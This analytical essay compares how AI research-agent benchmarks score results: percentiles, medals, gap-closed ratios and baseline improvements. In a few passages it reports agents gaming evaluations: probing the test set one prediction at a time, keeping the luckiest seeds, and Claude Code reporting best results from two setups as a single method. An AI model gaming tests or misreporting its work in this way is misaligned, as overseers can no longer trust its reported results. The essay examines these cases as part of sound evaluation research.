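Plain AIDE won twice as many golds as Fusion, which merges several candidate programs into one, but its mean percentile is ten points lower. *MLE-World* presents this as a case where the gold rate reverses the ranking by mean percentile. It is weaker evidence against the medal rate, because both agents won 11 medals.

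Most of Fusion's ten-point lead comes from submitting valid files more often. Invalid submissions score zero, and plain AIDE had 11 of them in 51 attempts, compared with Fusion's two. Among valid submissions, AIDE averages 47.0 and Fusion 49.1. Readers could have seen most of the difference without percentiles, in the valid submission rate that MLE-bench already reports.

### AIRA2 and CobraAgent

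Hambardzumyan and colleagues make a similar argument with much stronger agents. AIRA2, developed at Meta, runs eight experiments at a time, each on its own GPU. They tested it on 30 MLE-bench contests, including 20 of medium complexity. They prefer percentiles to medal rates because percentiles are continuous, cover the whole range of performance and avoid the noise near medal thresholds. They point out that an agent that climbs from the 5th percentile to the 55th on a hard contest has made real progress, but its medal rate stays at zero.

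In one such case from their own results, AIRA2 averaged the 39th percentile after three hours and the 53rd after 12 on a contest that involves assigning 3,474 possible labels to images. None of its runs had passed the 60th percentile by then, and no MLE-bench contest awards bronze below that level.

The table compares AIRA2, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, with CobraAgent, the strongest rival by percentile. All figures are percentages:

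| Agent | Time | Mean percentile | Any medal | Silver or gold | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRA2 | 3 hours | 71.7 | 54.4 | 47.8 | 28.9 |
| AIRA2 | 24 hours | 81.5 | 72.2 | 65.6 | 41.1 |
| AIRA2 | 72 hours | 83.1 | 76.7 | 73.3 | 52.2 |
| CobraAgent | 24 hours | 72.7 | 78.9 | 53.3 | 16.7 |

At 24 hours, AIRA2 leads by nearly nine points in percentile rank, but CobraAgent has the higher medal rate. CobraAgent must therefore rank very low when it misses a medal. If both agents' medal-winning attempts averaged the 90th percentile, CobraAgent's other attempts averaged about the 8th and AIRA2's about the 59th. Someone who needs a usable result on every problem would prefer AIRA2. AIRA2 also has far more golds, so CobraAgent leads on medal rate only because bronze and gold count equally.

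In the 24-hour comparison, AIRA2 uses eight GPUs and CobraAgent uses one. AIRA2 therefore uses as many GPU-hours in three hours as CobraAgent does in its full run. At that equal budget of 24 GPU-hours, the two have about the same percentile rank, but CobraAgent's medal rate is 24 percentage points higher.

### Medical imaging and the floor at zero

Agents look far worse by percentile in *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2025), a benchmark of 20 tasks from ten medical-imaging competitions. Three agents had 24 hours per task, with GPT-5 as the language model. Their mean percentiles were 9.1 for AIDE, 4.5 for ML-Master and 12.2 for R&D-Agent. Of the 60 results, 32 were at the 0th percentile and another three were failures, which also count as zero.

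A zero here doesn't mean last place among all entrants. Kenia and colleagues compare each agent only with the top ten human entries, or fewer if a leaderboard has fewer. With ten humans, the formula is

percentile = 1 − (rank − 1) / 10

so first place scores 100% and 11th place scores 0%. In a contest with 200 entrants, HumanRank would give 11th place 94.5%. Many of the agents' raw scores are so poor that they would probably rank low on a full leaderboard too, but the zeros alone can't show this.

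The floor also hides large differences between agents. In several tasks, the agent outlines structures in a scan, and the Dice score measures how well its outline overlaps with an expert's, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. On brain arteries in magnetic resonance scans, ML-Master scored 0.26 and R&D-Agent 0.50, compared with 0.81 for the human entry. Both agents are at the 0th percentile, as are agents that scored 0.00 on a pathology task.

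Percentile rank also doesn't reflect improvement in scores that remain below those of every human team. When Kenia and colleagues gave the agents three days instead of one, ML-Master's Dice score for outlining stroke damage rose from 0.00 to 0.36, but its percentile stayed at zero. Someone looking only at the percentile would wrongly conclude that the extra time didn't help.

In the same three-day test, R&D-Agent scored 0.04 but ranked at the 25th percentile. This is possible because the benchmark ranks entries on each of a task's metrics and averages the ranks. An agent that beats all ten humans on one of four metrics and loses to all of them on the other three has an average rank of 8.5, which converts to 25%. By contrast, coming 11th on all four gives an agent a percentile of zero, even if it narrowly misses tenth place each time.

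### Crowded leaderboards and weak entries

Above the floor, percentiles can exaggerate small differences. In the contest on converting written English into its spoken form, an accuracy of 0.964 ranks at the 6th percentile and 0.990 at the 47th. *MLE-World* acknowledges this limit and averages over 17 contests so that no single leaderboard dominates. The average still gives extra weight to improvements where teams' scores are closest together, whether or not those improvements matter to a user.

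Short leaderboards have the same problem. On a ReX-MLE task that involved judging CT image quality, R&D-Agent's score rose from 2.66 to 2.70 with the longer time limit, and its percentile jumped from 50 to 83. On a task that involved classifying brain arteries, its accuracy fell from 0.28 to 0.26, and its percentile dropped from 50 to 25. Both changes in raw score are too small to be convincing from a single run.

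A percentile also depends on who else entered. Suppose 400 of the 1,200 teams in a contest uploaded one poor file and never returned. An agent in 300th place scores 75%, but without those 400 teams it would score 62.5% for the same work against the same serious competitors. The medal thresholds would move much less, from 120th place to 100th for bronze and from 12th to 11th for gold.

It's unclear how much such entries inflate real scores. *The ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor III competition* (2020), an overview of a Kaggle contest on predicting buildings' energy use, reports that most participants belonged to Kaggle's two lowest ranks and that about 90% of them won no medal. Only the top 10% of all entrants won medals, so an average group would have done equally well, and the figure doesn't show that the field was full of weak entries. About a third of the 29 Grandmasters won a medal, which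 shows that they were stronger than average but not that the rest had given up.

Rank also doesn't measure how far an agent is from the winner. An agent in tenth place out of 1,000 has a HumanRank of 99%, whether its error is 1% higher than the winner's or twice as high. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) measures distance on the same leaderboards, placing the worst human score at 0 and the best at 100. On this scale, one broken entry can set the zero point and push every agent's score toward 100.

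*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* scores a do-nothing submission as 0 and the gold threshold as 100. On ten contests, its agents running GPT-6 Sol averaged between 92 and 95. The agents came close to gold in raw performance, but a large share of the human teams may fall within the remaining few points.

All these measures use MLE-bench's rebuilt test sets and old leaderboards. *CoMind* (2025) avoids both by submitting an agent's predictions to eight Kaggle contests while they were still running. It reports positions as "Top %", where lower is better, so top 10% corresponds to the 90th percentile. A position in a running contest can still fall as other teams improve their entries.

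### The case for medals

Medal thresholds vary with the number of teams, whereas the 80th percentile counts the same in a contest with 50 teams as in one with 4,500. Chan and colleagues also wanted a demanding metric, with a ceiling comparable to what the best Kaggle competitors achieve after years of effort. An agent can have a respectable mean percentile without a single strong result. For example, one agent might reach the 60th percentile in every large contest, while another wins half of them and reaches only the 20th percentile in the rest. Both average about 60, but only the second wins any medals, and it is more useful to someone looking for new best results.

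Percentiles also compress differences at the top of the leaderboard. In a contest with 1,200 teams, the range from bronze to gold spans nine percentile points, although Hambardzumyan and colleagues note that each further gain means beating more skilled competitors. Between 24 and 72 hours, AIRA2's mean percentile rose by only 1.6 points while its gold rate rose by 11. Each figure is based on 90 attempts, so some of the gold-rate increase could be chance, but even a real increase of that size would barely change the mean percentile.

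Percentiles vary less between runs than medal rates do, but they also differ less between agents, so the claim that they are less noisy holds only in part. Going from one GPU to eight raised AIRA2's 24-hour percentile by 2.9 standard errors and its medal rate by 2.3, so the improvement was clearer in the percentile. Switching from Gemini 3.0 to Gemini 3.1 raised both by about two standard errors.

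The shortage of medals in *MLE-World* is partly due to its agents, which wrote code using a model with only nine billion parameters. Agents that win medals in more than 70% of contests have far fewer contests where medals don't register progress, but they still have some. With Gemini 3.0, AIRA2 was still at the 5th percentile after 24 hours in a contest on smartphone positioning, and at the 8th in one on toxic comments. In such contests, a percentile can show progress long before an agent is close to a medal.

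## ResearchGym and FML-bench, with published methods or baselines as the anchor

Two benchmarks from 2026 take their anchors from published research instead of leaderboards. ResearchGym compares an agent with the method that a recent paper proposed. FML-bench gives the agent an established method to improve, scores that method as 0, and has no human result at the top of its scale.

### How ResearchGym scores an agent

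*ResearchGym* has five tasks, each built from a 2025 paper highlighted by a leading conference (ICML, ICLR or ACL). Its creators started with 1,387 candidate papers, cut them to 90 with automatic filters and chose the final five by hand. They kept each paper's data, evaluation scripts and baseline methods but removed its proposed method. The agent has to devise its own method and beat the baselines.

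The papers test their methods on several datasets or settings, and ResearchGym treats each of these as a sub-task, for a total of 39. Each task has a primary sub-task, which provides the main score:

score = agent's result / published method's result

The table shows this plain ratio for an agent running GPT-5, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per run. The baseline column comes from applying the same formula to the baselines' raw scores.

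| Task | Strongest baseline | Average of three runs | Best of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning (adding new classes without forgetting old ones) | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Tokenizing materials-science text | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Matching images and captions | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Explaining time-series predictions | 0.96 | 0.64 | 1.07 |
| Reinforcement learning from replayed experience | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
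| **Average** | **0.95** | **0.39** | **0.76** |

The agent's best-of-three average of 0.76, which looks like about three-quarters of human performance, is below the baselines' average of 0.95. The agent would have scored higher by submitting the strongest baseline unchanged.

### One success in 15 runs

The agent beat the strongest baseline in only one of its 15 runs (6.7%). On average, it produced valid results on 26.5% of the sub-tasks. In three runs, it had no valid result even on the primary sub-task, and these failures count as zero in the averages.

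The successful run was on the time-series task, which comes from an ICML 2025 Spotlight paper. The task uses two versions of a metric called CPD, which measures how well an explanation picks out the data behind a model's prediction:

| | CPD (A) | CPD (Z) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest baseline | 0.448 | 0.573 |
| Published method | 0.463 | 0.602 |
| Agent, best run | 0.589 | 0.525 |
| Agent, average of three runs | 0.329 | 0.337 |

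The agent beat the published method by 27% on the first version but fell below even the baseline on the second. Its score of 1.07 is the average of the two ratios, 1.27 and 0.87. If success had required beating the baseline on both versions, the agent would have had no successes in 15 runs.

The other two runs on this task averaged about 0.20 on CPD (A), less than half the baseline's score. The best run shows that the agent could sometimes find a strong method, but the average is a better guide to what a user would get from a single attempt. With only 15 runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 30%.

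As on most RE-Bench tasks, the agent can measure its own score, so a user could pick the best of three runs. But even the best run scored below the baseline on four of the five tasks.

The benchmark's makers gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, but most runs made no further progress. They also tested two commercial coding agents. Codex, with GPT-5.2-Codex, averaged 0.62, and Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.24 because it had no valid result on three tasks. In one run, Claude Code checked a log file at least six times after training had crashed. It noticed the file had stopped changing but assumed the output was delayed and kept waiting. All of these models are now about a year old or older, and newer ones may be much more reliable.

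### Published methods and contest winners

MLRC-Bench compares agents with contest winners, while ResearchGym compares them with published methods. Thousands of teams may compete to maximize the score in a contest, but a published method is usually the work of one team, and reviewers judge it on its new ideas as well as its score. That team may have left out tricks, such as combining several models, that would raise the score but add nothing to the paper. Like RE-Bench's reference solutions, a published method should therefore be easier to beat than a contest winner.

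The lower anchor is often stronger than in a contest, though, because a paper usually compares its method with the best earlier ones, while a contest's starter baseline may be deliberately simple. Researchers typically run these comparisons themselves and have more reason to tune their own method than its rivals. That can widen the gap between the anchors, but in ResearchGym it is still narrow. On CPD (A), the published method is only 0.015 above the baseline, whose results have a standard deviation of 0.013. The gap-closed formula would give the agent's best run 940% on CPD (A) and −166% on CPD (Z). The plain ratio avoids these extremes, but it makes results below the baseline look respectable.

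An agent may also have read the published human solution, just as it may have read Kaggle winners' accounts of their methods. ResearchGym's makers chose papers that probably appeared after the models' training data ended. They also limited web searches to material from before October 2024 and blocked 160 web addresses related to the papers. These precautions are reasonable for GPT-5 but won't work for newer models, whose training data may include the papers.

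When GPT-5 was given the core idea of the withheld method, its score on the materials task rose from 0.49 to 0.83, still below the baseline's 0.99. On the reinforcement learning task, it understood the idea but never got the central component to work, and scored 0.02. As with the human ideas in MLRC-Bench, the main difficulty was turning an idea into working code, so an agent that programs better could gain much more from having read the paper.

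### What a score above 100% means

More agents have beaten published results on AIRS-Bench, which takes 20 tasks from 17 machine learning papers and provides no starter code. In *AIRS-Bench*, Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026) found that agents beat the best published result on four tasks and fell short on the other 16. Hambardzumyan and colleagues later reported that AIRA2 beat the best published result on six.

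The number of tasks won is easier to interpret than the size of the scores. *AI Research Preference Models* gives the benchmark's formula:

score = (φ(agent) − φ(worst)) / (φ(published) − φ(worst))

φ(s) = −log₁₀ |s − best possible score|

Here, "worst" is the lowest score of any agent in the comparison, so the zero point isn't a human baseline. The logarithm stretches the scale near a perfect result. If the worst agent has an accuracy of 0.60 and the published method 0.80, an agent that reaches 0.90 would score 150% on a plain gap scale and 200% on the AIRS-Bench scale. At 0.99, the scores would be 195% and 532%, and an accuracy of 1 would have an infinite score on the AIRS-Bench scale.

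A valid score above 100% shows that the agent beat the paper's result on a particular metric and dataset. It doesn't show that the agent is a better researcher than the people who wrote the paper. AIRS-Bench keeps the published results it had at release, so agents may have newer tools than the researchers did, as on MLE-bench. The original researchers might also do better with the same tools and a second attempt.

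The result's validity also matters, as does whether the agent could repeat it. On ResearchGym's image-matching task, Claude Code ran one setup good at finding captions and another good at finding images, then reported the best result from each as if they came from a single method. The benchmark's makers rejected the submission. The successful GPT-5 run on the time-series task is more credible. Its lead of 0.126 on CPD (A) is far larger than the published method's standard deviation of 0.007, and its method was different from the withheld one. But it was a single run, and it led on only one of two metrics.

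### FML-bench has no human upper anchor

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares agents on 18 tasks from areas such as privacy, fairness and continual learning. Each task starts with working code for an established method, and the agent has 100 steps to improve it. The benchmark then takes the version with the best validation result and runs it on a separate test set, as MLRC-Bench does.

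The score, called normalized test improvement, is

improvement = max(0, (agent − baseline) / |best possible − worst possible|)

with the subtraction reversed when lower raw scores are better. Accuracy has a worst possible value of 0 and a best possible value of 1, so raising it from 0.60 to 0.65 scores 5%. A strong human result of 0.70 or 0.95 would make no difference. People enter the formula only through the baseline, which is a method they designed.

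The formula also differs from the share of the distance to perfection, because the denominator includes the part of the scale below the baseline. On an image task with a baseline accuracy of 0.863, a perfect agent would score only 13.7%. On a fairness task, the baseline has a disparity of 0.173 between two groups, and two agents that almost completely removed it scored only 17.3%. A perfect agent would average about 53% over the 18 tasks, so the leading agent's 19.3% is more than a third of the maximum.

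Three tasks have no worst possible value, so Zou and colleagues measure from the baseline instead. The score on these tasks is the share of the distance from the baseline to a perfect result that the agent covers, and it can reach 100%. One of the three tests whether a language model can forget part of its training data, and all six agents scored between 79% and 97% on it. This task contributes over a quarter of the leading agent's average. Zou and colleagues warn that the average mixes different scales.

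Even 97% on the forgetting task is less impressive than it sounds, because the score is high mainly due to a very bad baseline. The raw score is −log₁₀(p), where p comes from a statistical test comparing the model with one that never saw the data. The baseline scores 166.8, and an agent at 97% still scores about 5. That is a p-value of around five in a million, so the test can still easily distinguish the two models.

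The formula also sets negative results to zero, which can raise averages. An agent that gains 3 points in one run and loses 3 in the next has made no progress overall, but its average score is 1.5.

### Differences too small to rank the leading agents

Zou and colleagues ran six agent programs with the same language model, GPT-5.4. The AI Scientist v2, which uses a complex tree search, averaged 19.3%. Autoresearch, which simply keeps each change that improves the validation score, averaged 19.2%. Without the forgetting task, Autoresearch would be slightly ahead. With only three runs per task, neither difference is a good reason to prefer one program over the other.

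Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, used FML-bench to test agents that had rewritten their own code. Starting from a simplified version of AIDE, their system spent eight days proposing changes to the agent program and keeping those that improved its results on a separate set of tasks. The underlying language models stayed fixed. The table shows the results on FML-bench and on ALE-Bench, a set of programming-contest problems, with standard errors:

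| Agent | FML-bench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 1536 ± 33 |
| Self-improved agent, step 47 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 1713 ± 26 |
| Self-improved agent, step 85 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 1790 ± 9 |
| Agent developed by people over two years | 19.6% ± 1.0 | 1511 ± 35 |

On FML-bench, the final agent scores 4.9 points higher than the starting agent. This gain is more than three times the standard error of the difference, so it is probably real. The final agent's 0.3-point lead over the human-developed agent is only a fifth of the standard error. Reliably detecting a true difference of that size would take at least 300 runs per task instead of three. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that the margins between leading agents are small compared with the variation between seeds. The near-tie doesn't extend to ALE-Bench, where the final agent is clearly ahead of the human-developed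 one.

### Performance gap recovered as a score for agents

Wen and colleagues' study of weak-to-strong training also uses a non-human upper anchor, the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents' score of 97% therefore means that their method worked almost as well as training on those answers. It doesn't mean that they reached 97% of human research performance. The human researchers scored 23%, and with that as the upper anchor, the agents would score about 420%.

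Such a score would exaggerate the agents' advantage. The agents used 800 hours between them, far more than the two researchers had in their seven days, and Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000. The agents could also submit predictions to the test set as often as they liked. Some tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest. Others worked out the correct answers to individual test questions by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

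Tests on new data are therefore better evidence than the 97%. The agents' best method also worked on math and coding problems, while a second method worked on math but failed on coding. Wen and colleagues then tried another top method, which had recovered 78% of the gap, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they failed to get a useful signal from the model, and they don't see the small gain as a basic limit of the method.

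A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), compares agents with a larger group of people. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce faults such as deception, and their best methods could outperform ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop one idea as a one-shot proposal. The agents could run experiments and revise their methods, so the comparison doesn't show how the researchers would have done with the same opportunity.

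## The same results under different scoring rules

The MLRC-Bench paper scores the same attempts in two ways, and a different model comes first in each. In the main table, which gives the share of the gap closed, Gemini-exp-1206 comes first with an average of 9.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes last with −5.2%. In an appendix table, which gives the percentage improvement over the baseline, Claude comes first with 31.9% and Gemini second with 25.0%. The top human entries improved on the baseline by an average of 280.7%.

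Other published results can also be rescored with a formula their benchmark didn't use. The figures below are new calculations of this kind unless they are credited to a paper or marked as published. The last digit of a new figure may be slightly off because the published inputs are rounded.

### Why Claude is last in one table and first in the other

These are the figures that Zhang and colleagues published for the two models, with the tasks in order of how much the top human entry improved on the baseline:

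| Task | Human improvement | Gemini improvement | Claude improvement | Gemini gap closed | Claude gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor trigger recovery | 621.3% | 80.4% | 247.9% | 12.9% | 39.9% |
| Next product recommendation | 412.6% | 0.6% | 12.3% | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| Cross-domain meta-learning | 304.5% | −3.2% | −14.9% | −1.1% | −4.9% |
| Temporal action localization | 284.6% | −1.3% | 2.2% | −0.5% | 0.8% |
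| Rainfall prediction | 212.0% | 91.4% | 31.0% | 43.1% | 14.6% |
| LLM merging | 68.2% | 3.4% | 3.4% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Machine unlearning | 61.9% | 3.5% | −58.6% | 5.6% | −94.7% |
| **Average** | **280.7%** | **25.0%** | **31.9%** | **9.3%** | **−5.2%** |

If S is the agent's score, B the baseline's and H the human's, the agent's percentage improvement is (S − B)/B, the human's is (H − B)/B, and the gap closed is (S − B)/(H − B). Dividing the agent's percentage improvement by the human's gives the gap closed. On backdoor recovery, the agent improved on the baseline by 247.9% and the human by 621.3%, so the agent closed 39.9% of the gap.

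Gap closed divides an agent's improvement by the human improvement, which is ten times as large on backdoor recovery as on unlearning. Claude had its best result on backdoor recovery and its worst on unlearning, where it made the score 58.6% worse. Because the human improvement on unlearning was only slightly larger, at 61.9%, Claude's gap closed there is −94.7%. This task accounts for 14.3 of the 14.5 points by which Gemini leads in average gap closed. In the percentage table, unlearning lowers Claude's average relative to Gemini's by only 8.9 points, while backdoor recovery raises it by 23.9.

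The percentage table weights each task in proportion to the human improvement on it, so backdoor recovery gets 32% of the total weight and unlearning gets 3%. The average gap closed weights all seven tasks equally, at about 14% each. Claude's average improvement of 31.9% is 11.4% of the human average of 280.7%, and Gemini's is 8.9%. If the division is done for each task before averaging, Claude's share of the human improvement is −5.2% instead of 11.4%.

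Neither set of weights reflects how hard or important the tasks are. The weight on backdoor recovery is especially hard to defend, since the human improvement there is so large partly because the baseline's predictions were close to random. If the starter code had scored 41% higher on that task, Claude's average improvement would have fallen from 31.9% to 17.5% and Gemini would have tied with it. The same change would have moved each model's average gap closed by less than one point. Gap closed is more stable than average improvement when a baseline is very weak, but less stable when the human entry's lead over the baseline is relatively small, as on unlearning.

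### Means, medians and outlier tasks

Average gap closed also depends on how the seven task scores are combined:

| Way of combining the tasks | Gemini | Llama | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (published) | 9.3 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 4.2 | −5.2 |
| Mean, with negative scores set to zero | 9.5 | 7.1 | 8.7 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Median | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Mean without each model's best and worst tasks | 4.6 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
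| Mean without rainfall | 3.7 | 2.1 | −1.6 | 0.7 | −8.5 |
| Mean without unlearning | 9.9 | 6.3 | 9.3 | 4.3 | 9.7 |

Gemini leads in every row, but its score varies with the averaging method. A reader could fairly say that it closes 9.9% of the gap or 3.7%. The median of 5.0% is closer to its result on a typical task than the published 9.3%.

Claude's position is much less secure. Setting negative scores to zero moves it from last place to second, half a point behind Gemini. The argument for this change applies only when users can tell that the agent's method is worse than the baseline, since they would then keep the baseline. Claude's unlearning method beat the baseline on the development data and did worse only on the hidden test, so someone relying on the development score would have adopted it. The negative score then reflects a real loss in performance, though −94.7% exaggerates it because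 the human improvement on that task was the smallest of the seven.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the gap formula to combine a model's results across tests, with other models' scores as the anchors. It keeps scores below 0 and above 1.

A median limits the influence of an extreme score without changing the score, but it can ignore real progress. GPT-4o closed 47.5% of the gap on rainfall prediction, and its median would still be 0.6% if it had closed 100%. As a compromise, the interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. A quarter of seven tasks rounds down to one, so the fourth row of the table drops one score at each end. *ANO* (2026), a paper on training agents by trial and error, reports the interquartile mean, mean and median of its Atari scores so readers can see when the three differ.

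A single task can make the mean meaningless, because one infinite score makes the mean infinite however the agent did on the other tasks. A median can stay finite. *AIRA_2* lists an infinite score on the AIRS-Bench scale for a task about working out what a pronoun refers to, and notes that such scores usually come from unfair solutions.

### MLRC-Bench scored by other benchmarks' rules

ResearchGym divides an agent's raw score by the human's. Under that rule, Gemini's average result on MLRC-Bench could be reported as 40% of the winners' performance instead of 9.3% of the gap closed. But the unmodified baselines already average 34%, so most of each model's score comes from the starter code. Claude scores 35%, slightly above the baselines, although its average gap closed is negative. The five models differ by less than five points on this scale.

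The other rules produce larger differences:

| Rule | Gemini | GPT-4o | Llama | o3-mini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchGym: share of the human's raw score | 40.1% | 38.5% | 38.2% | 36.8% | 35.3% |
| DeltaML-Bench: percentage improvement, negatives set to zero | 25.6% | 24.3% | 20.5% | 13.7% | 42.4% |
| MLGym: average ratio to the best agent (lower is better) | 1.14 | 1.15 | 1.17 | 1.23 | 1.08 |
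| TML-Bench: position between the worst and best agents | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| FML-bench: share of head-to-head comparisons won | 61% | 43% | 39% | 18% | 54% |

*DeltaML-Bench* (2026), in which agents try to improve on the results of published papers, uses percentage improvement over the published result and scores anything below that result as zero. This rule favors Claude more than any other in the table, because Claude's gain over the weak backdoor baseline counts in full and its failure on unlearning subtracts nothing. Without backdoor recovery, its average would drop from 42.4% to 8.2%, well below Gemini's 16.5%.

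Claude also ranks first under MLGym's rule. On unlearning, Claude is scored as 1.09 times worse than the best agent because of the penalty for failing to beat the baseline, although its actual score was about 2.5 times worse. The average in the table is a geometric mean. A ratio near 1 does not show how close any of these models came to the human winners.

*TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of tabular-data tasks, gives the best model on each task a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0. Claude was either best or worst on every MLRC-Bench task, counting ties, so under this rule it gets four ones and three zeros. Gemini's score of 0.59 reflects only its position among five models that all did badly. Adding the human winners as a sixth competitor would lower Gemini's score to 0.15 and Claude's to 0.07.

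The last row uses a second measure from FML-bench, the win rate, which is how often an agent's raw score is strictly better than another agent's on the same task. Stretching or compressing the metric can't change which agent wins, so MLRC-Bench's two tables give the same win rates. The disadvantage is that the win rate ignores the size of a lead. Llama's narrow lead over Gemini on unlearning (6.2% against 5.6% of the gap) counts as much as Claude's much larger lead over Gemini on backdoor recovery.

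For this reason, *InnoGym* (2025), a benchmark of agents' capacity for innovation, rejects ranks as a measure of progress. Three of its tasks come from optimization contests that published scores based on ranks. *InnoGym* converted these to a scale based on the best and worst known results, so that a new solution could get its own score.

The choice of pass mark can change which model leads. Zhang and colleagues count an attempt as a success if it closes at least 5% of the gap. Gemini and Llama then succeed on three tasks and the other models on two. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* lists a benchmark where success usually requires a 10% improvement over the baseline. With that pass mark, Claude would succeed on three tasks and every other model on two. The difference comes from Claude's result on product recommendation, which is 12.3% better than the baseline but closes 3.0%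 of the gap.

### Where medals fall on a gap scale

MLE-bench's contests have no starter baseline, but the median team can serve as the lower anchor and the gold threshold as the upper one. Fang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MLZero*, list the median and the three medal thresholds for 21 of the 22 Lite contests. The last two columns below show how far along the way from median to gold the bronze and silver thresholds are:

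| Contest | Median | Bronze | Silver | Gold | Bronze position | Silver position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLSP 2013 Birds | 0.8657 | 0.8737 | 0.9004 | 0.9353 | 11% | 50% |
| Random Acts of Pizza | 0.5996 | 0.6921 | 0.7648 | 0.9791 | 24% | 44% |
| APTOS 2019 Blindness Detection | 0.8889 | 0.9145 | 0.9197 | 0.9305 | 62% | 74% |
| Plant Pathology 2020 | 0.9485 | 0.9736 | 0.9747 | 0.9784 | 84% | 88% |
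| Dog Breed Identification (lower is better) | 0.4721 | 0.0460 | 0.0054 | 0.0005 | 90% | 99% |
| Aerial Cactus Identification | 0.9991 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 100% | 100% |

Across all 21 contests, the bronze threshold averages 59% of the way from median to gold, with a range of 0% to 100%. The two contests at 0% involve converting written text into its spoken form. In both, the bronze threshold equals the median to four decimal places, probably because many teams had the same score. An agent that just earned bronze in every contest would have a medal rate of 100% and close 59% of this gap on average.

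Where the bronze threshold falls on a gap-closure scale depends heavily on how far ahead the top few teams were. In Random Acts of Pizza, where entrants predict which requests for free pizza succeed, silver required 0.765 and gold 0.979. A jump that large suggests some teams found something the others had missed, perhaps a flaw in the data. If their scores set the top of the scale, an ordinary good solution looks weak. A few unusual entries at the top have much less effect on the bronze threshold itself.

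Conversely, the medal rule gives no credit for some good results. MLZero, an agent from Amazon, scored 0.985 in a contest on toxic comments, about 64% of the way from median to gold, but bronze required 0.9864. On APTOS, it scored 0.904, about 36% of the way, and again won no medal. In the pizza contest, 24% of the way was enough for bronze.

Gap scores also distinguish between results above the gold threshold. MLZero scored 0.936 in the contest on detecting insults, where gold required 0.8332. That is 288% of the way from the median to gold, but it adds only one gold to a medal count. A score that far beyond the original leaderboard may reflect newer language models as much as the agent's own work. Fang and colleagues warn that many of these leaderboards are old, and their evaluation also ranks agents directly against one another.

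Failures show the main advantage of medals. In a contest on predicting New York taxi fares, the median error was 3.60 and gold required 2.83. None of the four agents in the MLZero paper beat the median:

| Agent | Error | Position from median to gold | Medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLZero | 5.111 | −198% | None |
| AIDE | 5.463 | −244% | None |
| MLAB | 10.022 | −841% | None |
| OpenHands | 1,053.080 | about −137,000% | None |

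OpenHands' taxi result, a single file of bad predictions, would lower an average over 21 contests by more than 6,500 percentage points. The medal rule gives all four agents zero on the taxi contest, which leaves the rest of the average intact. A gap scale for Kaggle contests would therefore need a lower limit on scores. Upgini's leaderboard for MLE-bench's tabular contests replaces the medal percentage with a normalized score.

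An agent's success rate also depends on which result counts as a pass. *The FM Agent* (2025) reports one agent's results at four levels on the full set of 75 contests. The agent submitted a valid file in 96.89% of attempts, beat the median team in 51.56%, won a medal in 43.56% and won gold in 22.67%.

The scoring rule affects how fast agents seem to improve. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of attempts and beat the median in 29.4%. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026) reports rates of 56.4% and 63.1% for ML-Master 2.0. The medal rate therefore grew 3.3-fold, while the rate of beating the median grew 2.1-fold. The increases differ because o1-preview often scored between the median and bronze. Only 57% of its above-median results won a medal, compared with 89% of ML-Master 2.0's.

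### Loss, perplexity and logarithms

The gap formula gives the same result for accuracy and error rate, but not for two metrics with a nonlinear relationship, such as loss and perplexity in language modeling. Loss is the average error in predicting the next piece of text, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between.

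In MLGym's language-modeling task, Nathani and colleagues name perplexity as the metric in their text but give losses in their tables. Taking the baseline as the lower anchor and the best agent, o1-preview, as the upper one gives two sets of scores for the same trained models:

| Model | Loss (published) | Perplexity | Gap closed in loss | Gap closed in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.673 | 107.0 | 0% | 0% |
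| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.476 | 87.9 | 28% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 4.361 | 78.3 | 44% | 53% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.166 | 64.5 | 72% | 78% |
| o1-preview | 3.966 | 52.8 | 100% | 100% |

Each model between the anchors gains six to nine points when scored on perplexity instead of loss. Lowering the loss by 0.1 cuts perplexity by about 9.5%, which is ten units when perplexity is 107 but five when it is 53. Early progress therefore earns more credit under perplexity. RE-Bench's transformation, log(loss − 1.5), has the opposite effect, and Gemini scores 69% under it.

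The models rank in the same order in both columns, but the choice of metric can still change a benchmark average. MLGym's ratios also depend on this choice. Gemini's loss is 1.05 times o1-preview's, while its perplexity is 1.22 times as high. Claude's ratio rises from 1.13 to 1.67. If MLGym had used perplexity for this task and changed nothing else, Claude's AUP would have dropped from 1.142 to about 1.129 and Gemini's from 1.140 to about 1.135. Gemini would have taken second place even though the underlying results were the same.

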